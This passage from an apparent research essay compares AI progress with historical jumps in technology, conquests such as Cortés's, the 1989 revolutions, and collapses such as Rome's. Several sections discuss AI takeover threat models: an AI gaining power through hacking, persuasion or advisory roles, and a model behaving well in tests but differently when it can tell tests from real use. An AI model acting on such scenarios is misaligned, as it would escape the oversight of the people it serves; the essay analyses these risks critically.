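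Sempere estimated an annual rate by averaging how long the big jumps other than printing took to arrive, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginnings, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, which implies about a 1% chance a year for a technology that jumps at some point. Multiplying by the 10% gives 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random.

That matches AI Impacts' figure, but partly by luck. Sempere counted whole technologies, while AI Impacts counted single measures, and a broad technology has many measures that might jump. The guess of one third has a little support, because eight of the fifty technologies were also in the larger study, and three of those had large, robust jumps.

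For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump, and 2% a year if it does. Sempere acknowledged using no formal method to reach these numbers. One reason for the increase was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 with about ten times as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as the largest before it. Critics replied that GPT-3 performed about as well as expected for its size, based on the results of earlier, smaller models.

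### Is AI a special case?

AI Impacts has also reviewed reasons to expect a jump from AI in particular. Its 2018 assessment counts only about five verified jumps of more than ten years, so it starts from a lower base rate than the finished study would support.

One argument for expecting a jump in AI is that human brains are not very different from those of other apes, yet humans have been vastly more successful, so a small improvement in AI might also have huge effects. AI Impacts answers that evolution was never selecting for science or engineering, so it is weak evidence about what happens when people deliberately aim for those abilities. Human success may also be due more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. Another argument is that intelligence might depend on one simple idea that somebody will suddenly find. But people have found many simple ideas before,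 and few of them caused jumps.

Copying an AI system can multiply the effect of a jump in capability, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. A company that has built a very capable system can run a great many copies of it, but companies can copy the previous system just as easily, so the new copies replace ones that were only slightly worse. AI Impacts was equally unconvinced that AI's contribution to AI research would produce a jump.

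The argument from uneven skills deserves more weight than AI Impacts gives it. To replace a person, a machine has to be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road may be much better than any human at noticing cyclists. AI Impacts replies that people can usually combine their own skills with those of a partly capable machine, so the benefits arrive gradually. It adds that new processes often replace old ones without large jumps. But it concedes that some advantages, such as speed, can't be shared in this way. Four of the ten events in the study come from crossing the Atlantic, where a new method, such as the aircraft, was already fast, or getting faster, before it could make the trip. Similarly, an AI system that works very fast but makes a serious mistake every few hours may be little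 help with a month-long project, then become very useful soon after the mistakes stop.

### What measures of AI show

AI Impacts examined two historical AI trends. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the boom in such networks, was also only a few years ahead of its trend, though it could be compared with just two years of earlier results.

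The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a newer measure from the research group Epoch AI, covers a wider range of abilities by combining many tests into a single score. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of ability. On three of them, the best fit was one straight line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, with a one-off jump between the two.

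AI appears to show the combination that Grace found in older technologies, a jump followed by faster progress. The jump was small. In Epoch AI's data, the best score before reasoning models was about 132, in May 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored about 142 that December. At the trend rate of 8 points a year, that gain would have taken 15 months. It took seven, so o1 was about eight months ahead of trend.

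The speed-up may not apply to everything AI does. The three measures that showed it rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because computers can check the answers. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts at unusual programming problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Index points also have no natural unit, so gaining twice as many a year doesn't necessarily mean AI is becoming useful twice as fast.

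Progress may have sped up again in 2026. Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, which is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The eight-point gap equals about half a year of progress at the rate that began in 2024. Earlier in the year, Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one strong result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that companies could not sustain.

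METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since studied Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That puts them about a year ahead of the old trend. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, or about five months ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

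METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks the length of task that AI can handle. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR (2026) found that this horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023. The slope has again changed without a large jump, though the measure might now miss one. METR considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and it has not tested every leading model.

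AI is advancing so fast that a jump of only a few years' progress would be dramatic. Suppose models suddenly went from doing tasks that take a person a working day to doing tasks that take a working year. That is a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings. At 131 days per doubling, it equals less than three years of progress. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years, so it would not record this one. A ten-year jump would require the tasks to become about 250 million times longer.

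## How quickly have political orders been overturned?

Political orders have sometimes fallen much faster than economies or most technologies have changed. Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital 28 months after landing in Mexico in 1519. In 1989 the Communist Party of Czechoslovakia gave up its monopoly on power within two weeks of the first big student protest. The western Roman Empire, however, lost its provinces over about a century, and some historians avoid the word "fall". People often had some warning of these events but seldom understood how serious it was.

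### Conquest by a few hundred men

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts in 2020, used three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that a small group with modest advantages can take over a much larger society. Two of the conquerors were Spanish, and the third, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for the king of Portugal.

| Leader | European soldiers | Opponents | What happened |
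|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Landed in April 1519 and took the capital in August 1521 |
| Pizarro | 168 | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Captured the emperor in 1532 and took the capital in 1533; the last Inca stronghold fell in 1572 |
| Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Several states, some with more cannon than he had | Planned the campaign in 1506; took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515 |

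Cortés didn't have permission for his expedition. He allied with towns that resented Aztec rule, entered the island city of Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and governed through him. When the governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses. The Spaniards recovered in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and returned the next year with a huge army of local allies.

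Francisco Pizarro's methods were similar. The Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war against his brother, agreed to meet him because Pizarro promised to come in peace. The Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa's retinue, seized him and gave orders through him for months before killing him. They then ruled through other Incas. Manco Inca, one of these puppet rulers, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital, Cuzco.

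Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. Horses, steel and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder ran short. Albuquerque's enemies had most of the weapons he had. Kokotajlo thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, taught them to use it and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than the Spanish did.

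Kokotajlo guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for about a century. Their opponents had never dealt with anything similar and often misjudged them. Kokotajlo is also struck by how little the conquerors knew about the places they invaded and how much they fought among themselves.

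Kokotajlo concludes from this that an AI system could take over without godlike technology, much initial knowledge of the world or the cooperation of every other AI. Better software for drones, hacking, military intelligence and persuasion might be enough, without any new physical technology. The conflict could also be between two groups of people. A group with AI advisers might defeat the other, and the advisers might gradually become the real rulers.

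Three cases prove very little if someone picked them for being extraordinary. Kokotajlo replies that these three came from one small region within a few decades, which would be an odd coincidence if luck or genius explained them. He also predicted from two of the cases that there would be a third, and then found Albuquerque's. But he is wrong that the conquistadors had few failures. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier failed to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto led more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539, conquered nothing and died there. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept most of their land for another three centuries.

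These failures suggest that centralised empires were easier to take over than looser societies. In Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards could kidnap an emperor whom people were used to obeying and take over a system that already collected tribute, but Florida had no such emperor.

### Disease, allies and civil war

Many historians consider disease the main reason that indigenous political orders in the Americas fell. Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492*, combined 119 regional estimates and put the population of the Americas before contact at about 60 million. That figure is uncertain, with an interquartile range of 45 to 78 million. They estimate that the population had fallen by about 90% by 1600. This was a loss of roughly 55 million people, or about a tenth of the world's population.

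Most of those deaths came too late to explain the fall of Tenochtitlan. Cortés had already captured Moctezuma when smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, with a force sent to arrest Cortés. It killed Moctezuma's successor after about 80 days in power and must have weakened the city's defence, but it also killed many of Cortés's allies. Great epidemics followed in 1545 and 1576. Disease is therefore a better explanation for why Spanish rule lasted than for the first victory. Each epidemic left fewer people who could have thrown the Spaniards out, while settlers kept arriving from Spain.

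In Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir several years before Pizarro arrived. Two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa won. Without that war, Pizarro would have met a united empire under an established ruler.

Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Albuquerque, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same infections as Europeans for centuries. He also argues that if disease cut an empire's strength by 90%, invaders who had been outnumbered ten thousand to one would still be outnumbered a thousand to one. A critic answered that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, and with it nearly all of its power. That is probably true, but neither empire had lost 90% of its people when the Spaniards arrived.

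The Albuquerque case is weaker than Kokotajlo suggests. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but that year Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and so never closed that route to rival merchants. More importantly, Albuquerque was capturing ports, which a strong navy can supply and defend from the sea, so his conquests are not an example of a small group taking over a whole society. His many victories on land against larger forces are still good evidence that numbers alone don't decide who wins.

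Local allies are a stronger reason than disease to doubt that a small Spanish force overthrew an empire by itself. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the final siege, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The armies were roughly equal in size, and Spaniards were about 1% of the winning side. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), rejects the story of a handful of brilliant adventurers largely for this reason, and stresses disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably have thought they were using the Spaniards to beat an old enemy. They kept some privileges afterwards, but as subjects of Spain.

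This supports one part of Kokotajlo's argument and weakens another. A few hundred men joined an existing conflict, made themselves useful to one side and ended up in charge of that side; they did not overpower millions by themselves. An AI system that many governments and companies relied on would have similar opportunities, because the world is at least as divided as Mexico was and each side would want the system's help against the others.

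In other respects, AI is quite unlike Cortés. He came from a society that the Aztecs knew nothing about and could not reach, whereas people build AI systems, can test them before using them, and supply the electricity and chips they run on. Some differences make AI more dangerous, since developers can copy a system thousands of times, while Cortés had to recruit his men one by one. The conquests also don't show whether an AI system would pursue power in the first place, because the conquistadors set out to gain it.

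The Aztecs had more warning than the speed of their defeat suggests. Their officials had met a Spanish expedition on the coast in 1518, and Cortés took about seven months to reach Tenochtitlan after landing. Moctezuma knew Cortés was coming and roughly how many men he had. But he had no way of knowing what those men would do, and by the time he found out, he was their prisoner. If this is the right comparison for AI, people may see a powerful system coming for years but have very little time to act once they understand the danger.

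### How one angry person can start a revolution

A revolution can overturn a political order without outsiders. At the start of 1989, communist parties governed all of eastern Europe, and by the end of the year they had lost control of most of it. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* describes how each success encouraged the next. Marches in Hungary pushed a reformist government into negotiations, the trade union Solidarity won Poland's June elections, and crowds in East Germany helped to open the Berlin Wall on 9 November. Students in Prague marched just over a week later. The historian Timothy Garton Ash joked at the time that the revolution had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary, ten weeks in East Germany and perhaps ten days in Czechoslovakia.

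The economist Timur Kuran had published a theory of such events that April. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, starts from the fact that people who hate their government often pretend to support it, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, each person weighs two things. One is reputation: supporting a side brings friends, rewards and safety, and brings more of them as that side grows. The other is integrity, since lying about one's views is unpleasant, and more so the further the lie is from the truth. A person joins the opposition when

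F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

S is the share of people expected to support the opposition openly, and x is how strongly this person privately prefers it, from 0 to 1. F and f are the reputational rewards for backing the opposition and the government, and N is the value of being honest. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, until S reaches the person's threshold and they switch. The formula does not include the benefits of a successful revolution, because one person's choice makes almost no difference to whether it succeeds.

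Thresholds can make a society extremely sensitive to small changes, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Kuran's article on eastern Europe, *Now out of Never* (1991), illustrates this with ten people. Each number in the table is one person's threshold, the percentage of the population that must already be protesting before that person will join. The first two rows are Kuran's example, and the others vary it.

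| Society | Thresholds of the ten people | Who ends up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| Second person angrier | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| Second person angrier, third more cautious | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |
| More discontented on average | 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 60, 100 | 10% |

In the quiet society, the first person protests regardless of what anyone else does. That makes 10%, but the next two people will join only once 20% are protesting, so nobody follows. Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter with an official, and her threshold drops from 20% to 10%. She joins, which makes 20%. The third person then joins, and the new total of 30% brings in the fourth, and so on until nine out of ten are protesting. The last person doesn't join, because that would require everyone to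 be protesting already.

If the third person had needed 30% instead of 20%, the same encounter would have produced two protesters and no revolution. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing everybody's threshold quite precisely, not just the average level of discontent. The society in the last row has an average threshold of 30, against 47 for the quiet one, but looks exactly as calm.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) summarises Lohmann's study of the Leipzig protests, which puts more weight on information than on social pressure. People watch a protest to learn how many others share their views, so its effect depends on whether the crowd is larger than they expected. Where protest is dangerous, even a small one can be a great surprise. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig and the police let them. Two weeks later the crowd was several times larger.

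### Why revolutions surprise people and then look inevitable

Even people well placed to predict revolutions have failed to see them coming. Kuran notes that Lenin told a Swiss audience in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. The tsar fell within two months. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. The Shah's wife first heard of Ayatollah Khomeini eight months before the end. Khomeini privately doubted in spring 1978 that the Shah would fall, and that December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

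A writer for openDemocracy recalls that before 1989, informed observers thought that Poland and Hungary might become almost free while remaining nominally communist, that the East Germans and Czechs would stay angry and isolated, and that Moscow would never give up Germany. They knew that communism was unpopular, but were wrong about how many people would act on it and what the Soviet Union would do.

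Governments were not much better informed, because honest answers are dangerous under a dictatorship, and the state hides what it learns. *Now out of Never* quotes a Czechoslovak government bulletin on public opinion that reminded pollsters not to show it even to their friends. In early 1990, when East Germans could speak freely, a survey asked them whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, and 76% said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

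After a government falls, people who hid their anger can talk about it, and people who were content have a reason to claim they were angry too. Historians then have plenty of grievances with which to explain the revolution. Tocqueville called the French Revolution inevitable even though he knew it had taken everyone by surprise. A revolution can be both, but Kuran thinks historians overestimate what people could have known at the time because they read later developments back into the past.

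The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe thresholds directly. Macy and Evtushenko list studies that have applied related models to events as varied as audience booing, crime sprees and school shootings, and a model that can fit so many outcomes after the fact is hard to prove wrong about any of them. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) offers some support for the theory. It used a computer simulation of a population that followed Kuran's rules and found that cascades were rare but could spread to everyone. This shows that the mechanism can work as Kuran describes, but not that it was the main one in 1989.

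Other accounts give more weight to governments. *Demise of the Soviet Bloc* attributes the collapse to changes in Soviet policy and a loss of will among hard-line leaders, as well as to popular courage. The historian Stephen Kotkin goes further, arguing that the communist establishment brought itself down everywhere except Poland. He compares East Germany to "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects that this leaves out too much of what the opposition did. Kotkin and Kuran mostly agree on the speed of the collapse, though, because a bank run is also a threshold process.

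Soviet policy is the harder problem for Kuran's theory. Soviet troops had crushed Hungary's revolution in 1956 and Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. When Mikhail Gorbachev made clear they would not do so again, he lowered almost everyone's threshold for joining the opposition across the region at once. That was a large, public change, unlike one person's bad experience at a ministry. Thresholds explain why the governments fell within weeks once people believed Gorbachev, and why the timing was so hard to foresee, but they don't show that the revolutions as a whole were unforeseeable.

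Large shocks might therefore warn of a dangerous period. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) argues that people take risks when they suddenly become worse off but stop once they get used to it, so a slow decline never produces a revolutionary moment, however far it goes. The paper calculates that the dangerous period lasts four to nine years for a shock eight times the smallest that people notice, and notes that the revolutions of 1789, 1917, 1979 and 1989 all came within about five years of a serious break. All four succeeded, so they can't show how often a similar shock leads to nothing. Even if the theory is correct, a government could learn from it only that the next few years were risky, not that it had ten days left.

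For AI, the useful lesson is that observed behaviour may not show what would happen under other conditions. A model may behave well in every test its developers give it and behave differently when the situation changes, much as East Germans marched in official parades until it was safe to stop. Copies of a model might also all change at the same point. Human societies have a few dissidents with low thresholds, whose protests give some early warning. *Tipping Points*, a set of teaching notes, describes a classroom in which every student will revolt as soon as one other person does. The class is completely peaceful until one student gets slightly angrier and revolts, and then all the others follow. A thousand copies of one AI system could be more like that classroom than like Leipzig, with little warning before they all change.

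Developers have tools that the East German secret police lacked. They can run the same model through thousands of invented situations, examine its internal workings to some extent and retrain it if they dislike what they find. These tools work less well if the model can tell a test from real use. Also, a model that misbehaves in a new situation was not necessarily hiding anything, as citizens do when they fear punishment. Its developers may never have tested it in that situation.

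### Did Rome fall or fade away?

Sometimes an order breaks down without anyone taking it over. Around 1200 BC, at the end of the Late Bronze Age, the palace kingdoms of Greece disappeared, the Hittite Empire in modern Turkey broke into small states, and Egypt began to lose its power abroad. Robert Drews argued in *The End of the Bronze Age* (1993) that raiders destroyed almost every important city in the eastern Mediterranean within forty or fifty years. Some cities seem to have had little warning. The last king of Ugarit, a port on the Syrian coast, wrote in a letter that seven enemy ships had already done great damage, and that his own army and fleet were away in Hittite lands. Ugarit was destroyed soon afterwards and never rebuilt.

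More recent work has weakened the case for a single sudden catastrophe. In *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies at the End of the Bronze Age* (2023), Jesse Millek examined 153 destructions that archaeologists had dated to around 1200 BC and concluded that 94 had the wrong date, rested on very little evidence or never happened. Luke Kemp, in *The rewards of ruin*, describes the breakdown as lasting a century or two. Egypt kept its pharaohs, and the coastal cities of Phoenicia went on to prosper. Ugarit's destruction was certainly sudden, but much of the region changed over several generations.

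Historians also disagree about how abruptly the Roman Empire fell in the west. Peter Heather's *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005) describes a collapse between 376, when Goths crossed the Danube, and 476, when a general deposed the last western emperor. Losing provinces cut the tax revenue that paid for soldiers, and with fewer soldiers the empire lost more provinces. The worst loss was North Africa, where the Vandals took Carthage in 439. Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) had encouraged historians to see a long transformation instead, in which Christianity, Latin and much of Roman law survived the end of the western emperors. The eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453.

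The two sides are partly describing different things. In 400 the western Roman government still ruled from northern Britain to Morocco, and 76 years later it no longer existed. That is abrupt in the sense that it happened within one long lifetime. Religion and language changed far more slowly, and the main change a farmer in Gaul noticed might have been who collected the rent.

Ordinary people may even have been better off after some collapses. Kemp argues that collapses are remembered as disasters because the rich and their scribes wrote the accounts, and that skeletons often suggest people's health improved. After the Late Bronze Age kingdoms fell, men in the eastern Mediterranean began to grow taller, and women's heights, which had been rising slowly, rose faster. People in Italy had also been getting taller before the Roman Empire, but under the empire this slowed so much that they ended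 up 8 cm shorter than if the earlier trend had continued. After the empire fell, heights rose across continental Europe, and tooth decay and bone damage became less common.

Kemp offers several reasons. Without tax collectors, farmers kept more of their grain, so they could grow less of it and raise more animals. People left crowded cities, where infections spread easily. Where the population fell, workers were scarcer and could bargain for more, as they did after the Black Death. Kemp also cites a review of 28 premodern states, which found that inequality in the average state was more than three-quarters of the maximum possible, where one person owns everything beyond what the others need to survive. Most people in a state that unequal would have little to lose if it fell.

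Collapses were still hard to live through. Archaeological estimates suggest that Greece lost 40–60% of its population at the end of the Bronze Age and Babylonia up to 75%. The city of Rome shrank from around a million people to about 30,000. Kemp thinks these figures probably overstate deaths, because archaeologists can't easily distinguish people who died from people who moved. In the Syrian civil war, about twenty people fled for every one who was killed, and many Romans presumably left when the free grain stopped. But if even a quarter of the missing Greeks died early, that was a catastrophe, even if the survivors were taller. An assessment of 3,539 skeletons from the Near East also found a wave of violence at the end of the Bronze Age. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of Kemp's book on collapse, stresses that he does not deny the horrors.

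The height evidence also has gaps. A rise in heights over two centuries is weak evidence about the first twenty years, which mattered most to the people living in them. The 8 cm figure assumes that an earlier trend would have continued for centuries, which few trends do. It also leaves out other losses, such as skills and comforts that western Europeans took centuries to recover. Still, Kemp makes a good case that the end of a state and a disaster for its people are separate events, and that one can happen without much of the other.

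People in the western Roman empire had plenty of warning of its fall, but they could easily overestimate or underestimate the danger. When the Visigoths sacked Rome in 410, St Jerome wrote that the whole world had perished with the city. The western empire lasted another 66 years, long enough for people to conclude that the alarm had been false. No single defeat brought down the empire, but each one left the government less able to deal with the next.

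A society that gradually handed its work and decisions to AI systems might weaken in a similar way, with no single step bad enough to make people stop. But AI would add new abilities to the economy, whereas the Roman government was running out of money and soldiers. The reasons ordinary people sometimes benefited from a collapse also mostly do not apply to AI. According to Kemp, about 90% of Romans lived in the countryside even at the empire's height, so most of them could keep feeding themselves without an emperor. Few people today could feed themselves if their institutions failed. Peasants who survived an epidemic or a war also gained because labour had become scarce, whereas advanced AI would make it abundant.

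## What has made past transformations permanent?

The farming and industrial revolutions lasted mainly because people came to need them, either to feed themselves or to keep up with their neighbours, so no government had to protect these changes. Political orders, by contrast, have needed constant defence, and even the strongest have eventually changed or fallen. Some researchers think advanced AI could make a political order as hard to undo as farming.

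### How changes become hard to undo

Population growth made farming permanent. The builders of Stonehenge could give up cereals because there were still few of them and they kept their livestock. Once the land was full, a family that stopped farming had nowhere to forage. By AD 1 there were about forty times as many people as foraging had once fed, so very few of them could have gone back to foraging.

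Competition can force people to adopt a technology even if they would prefer that nobody had it. By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were copying them within two years. A lord who refused to buy guns risked losing his land to one who did. By 1600 the army of one northern family had 1,200 gunners and 200 archers.

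Knowledge is almost impossible to destroy once people in many places have it. Britain tried to keep its cotton machinery to itself by forbidding skilled textile workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, left anyway in 1789 and built spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. After that, a British ban on machine spinning would have ended it only in Britain.

Running the old arrangement may also require skills that no longer exist. Inca officials kept their records on knotted cords called khipus. Scholars can read the numbers on many of the surviving cords, but they cannot decipher others that may record names or stories. Even if everyone in Peru wanted the Inca administration back, they could not run it as the Incas did.

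Laws and buildings can preserve a change too. In the twentieth century, many American cities began to require new shops and flats to provide parking. Buildings ended up further apart, walking took longer, and more people needed cars. Some cities have since dropped the requirement, but the existing buildings are still spread out.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan's retreat from firearms is the best-known case of a people abandoning a powerful technology. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made it famous with *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to Kirkus Reviews' (1979) summary of the book, Japanese guns were arguably better than European ones by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese turned away from them for more than 200 years, until an American fleet arrived. Perrin took this as proof that people can reverse technological change and that an economy can be prosperous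 without growing. The historian Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, could not see how it proved the second claim.

Historians of Japan reject most of Perrin's story. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collects records showing that ordinary villagers kept guns throughout the period, mainly for hunting and for protecting crops from animals. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In 1588 the government ordered villagers to hand over all their weapons, but officials were mostly interested in swords, because carrying one was a mark of the warrior class.

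The Japanese did make far fewer guns and stop fighting large wars with them. The shogun's government restricted gun-making to authorised smiths, and the number of gunsmiths in Sakai, a major centre, fell from a peak of 82 to about 20 by 1715. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes a partial defence of Perrin by Alexander Astroth, who argues that the government deliberately ended gun-making and innovation, and that peace had not simply made guns irrelevant.

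Even if Astroth is right, the government could sustain this policy only because it had beaten its rivals at home and had little to fear from abroad. That changed in 1853, when steam warships arrived from the United States, a stronger rival. Within fifteen years, Japan had ended its two-century pause in an arms race. Western fleets bombarded two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, in the 1860s. Both bought modern rifles, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogun.

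### What did Tasmania and Britain lose?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. In the 1960s the archaeologist Rhys Jones found that people there had once eaten a lot of fish and made bone tools, and that both disappeared from the record between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. Jones thought long isolation had slowly impoverished Tasmanian culture.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered a mechanism in 2004. In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight, and a larger population has more of these lucky few. The average skill changes in each generation by

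−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A skill declines if the number of learners, N, is below e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and β is how much the copies vary. A population needs about 600 learners to maintain a skill when α is seven times β, and about 4,500 for a harder skill, with α nine times β. Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people when Europeans arrived, so by this account the islanders could have kept simple skills while losing difficult ones.

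Critics doubt that the Tasmanians lost anything by accident. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the complexity of foragers' tools depends more on the environment than on population size, and that Tasmanian tools were adequate for the life people led. Hunting seals and gathering shellfish may have been a better use of time than fishing. People may have used bone points mainly to sew warm clothing, which they needed less after the ice age. The excavations show that the islanders stopped fishing, but cannot show whether they had forgotten how. Henrich's model plausibly explains how a small, isolated group could lose a skill, but the Tasmanian case is weak evidence that this has happened.

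Britain after Roman rule is a much clearer case. In the fourth century, even ordinary farms used good wheel-made pots from large potteries such as those near Oxford. By the later fifth century, people were shaping pots by hand and building almost entirely in timber. Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), argues that the potter's wheel disappeared from Britain for about 300 years. In the 670s, the abbot Benedict Biscop had to bring masons, and later glassmakers, from Gaul for a stone church in Northumbria.

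The potters had depended on customers in towns and the army, on roads, and on coins for payment. When Rome stopped sending soldiers' pay, specialists could no longer make a living and had no reason to train apprentices. A craft could then vanish in a generation or two without anyone deciding to give it up. Nobody disputes that these industries ended, but the decline may have been slower than it looks, because archaeologists date pots partly by the coins found with them, and few new coins reached Britain after about 402.

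People in all three places could survive without what they gave up. An English farmer could cook in an ugly pot, and for two centuries no enemy could exploit Japan's outdated guns. British farmers lost their tableware and tiled roofs but kept farming, because they would have starved otherwise. The reversals were also local. Continental masons still knew how to build in stone, and European gunsmiths had kept improving their weapons. A change is most likely to be permanent if giving it up would mean hunger or defeat, and if many separate communities can each sustain it.

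### Less to fall back on

The British could return to simpler crafts because most of them already lived on farms. Kemp argues that ordinary people often benefited from ancient collapses, but he does not expect them to benefit from a modern one. In an essay for Aeon, he points out that hunter-gatherers could live off the land, while people in industrial societies lack basic survival skills and mostly do not know how even a zip works. Groups and institutions hold that knowledge instead. Modern societies also have more dangerous things to lose control of; the Soviet Union, for example, had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it fell.

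Kemp's example of dependence on infrastructure is the New York blackout of July 1977, when looting broke out and police made 4,500 arrests. Losing electricity in 1877 would hardly have mattered to most New Yorkers. But the city's blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were mostly calm, so the disorder of 1977 probably had more to do with conditions in the city at the time than with the loss of electricity. Food is better evidence for Kemp's argument. Roughly half of the world's people eat crops grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which is made in large factories. If those factories stopped for several years, no older method of farming could replace all the lost food.

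On the other hand, libraries and factories in many countries hold the same technical knowledge, so a regional collapse today would be easier to recover from than the one in Britain. A worldwide collapse would be worse, because no equivalent of Gaul could send masons. Kemp also warns that tightly connected systems can spread failures past a certain point, which makes a collapse more likely to be worldwide.

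The same dependence could make AI hard to give up. If hospitals and power grids came to rely on AI systems, and the people who once did the work retired without training successors, switching the systems off might be as dangerous as switching off the electricity.

### Did slavery have to end?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes whether a change lasts from whether it had to happen. He calls a change contingent if it could easily have failed to happen had a few people or events been different. Farming was not contingent, since people in the Near East, China, Mexico and eastern North America took it up independently. MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery may well have been contingent.

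Slavery had existed in most large societies for thousands of years, and few people before the eighteenth century had called for ending it everywhere. MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who traces the British campaign against slavery to a small network of activists, many of them Quakers, and to the particular politics of the years after the American Revolution. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire. It paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's annual spending.

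The main argument that abolition was bound to come is economic. The historian Eric Williams claimed in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery once the Caribbean plantations were in decline, and others have argued that industry works better with free labour. Later research found that the plantations were still profitable when Parliament acted. Industrial economies have also used forced labour. In 1944 about a quarter of the workers in Nazi Germany were foreigners, most of them there against their will.

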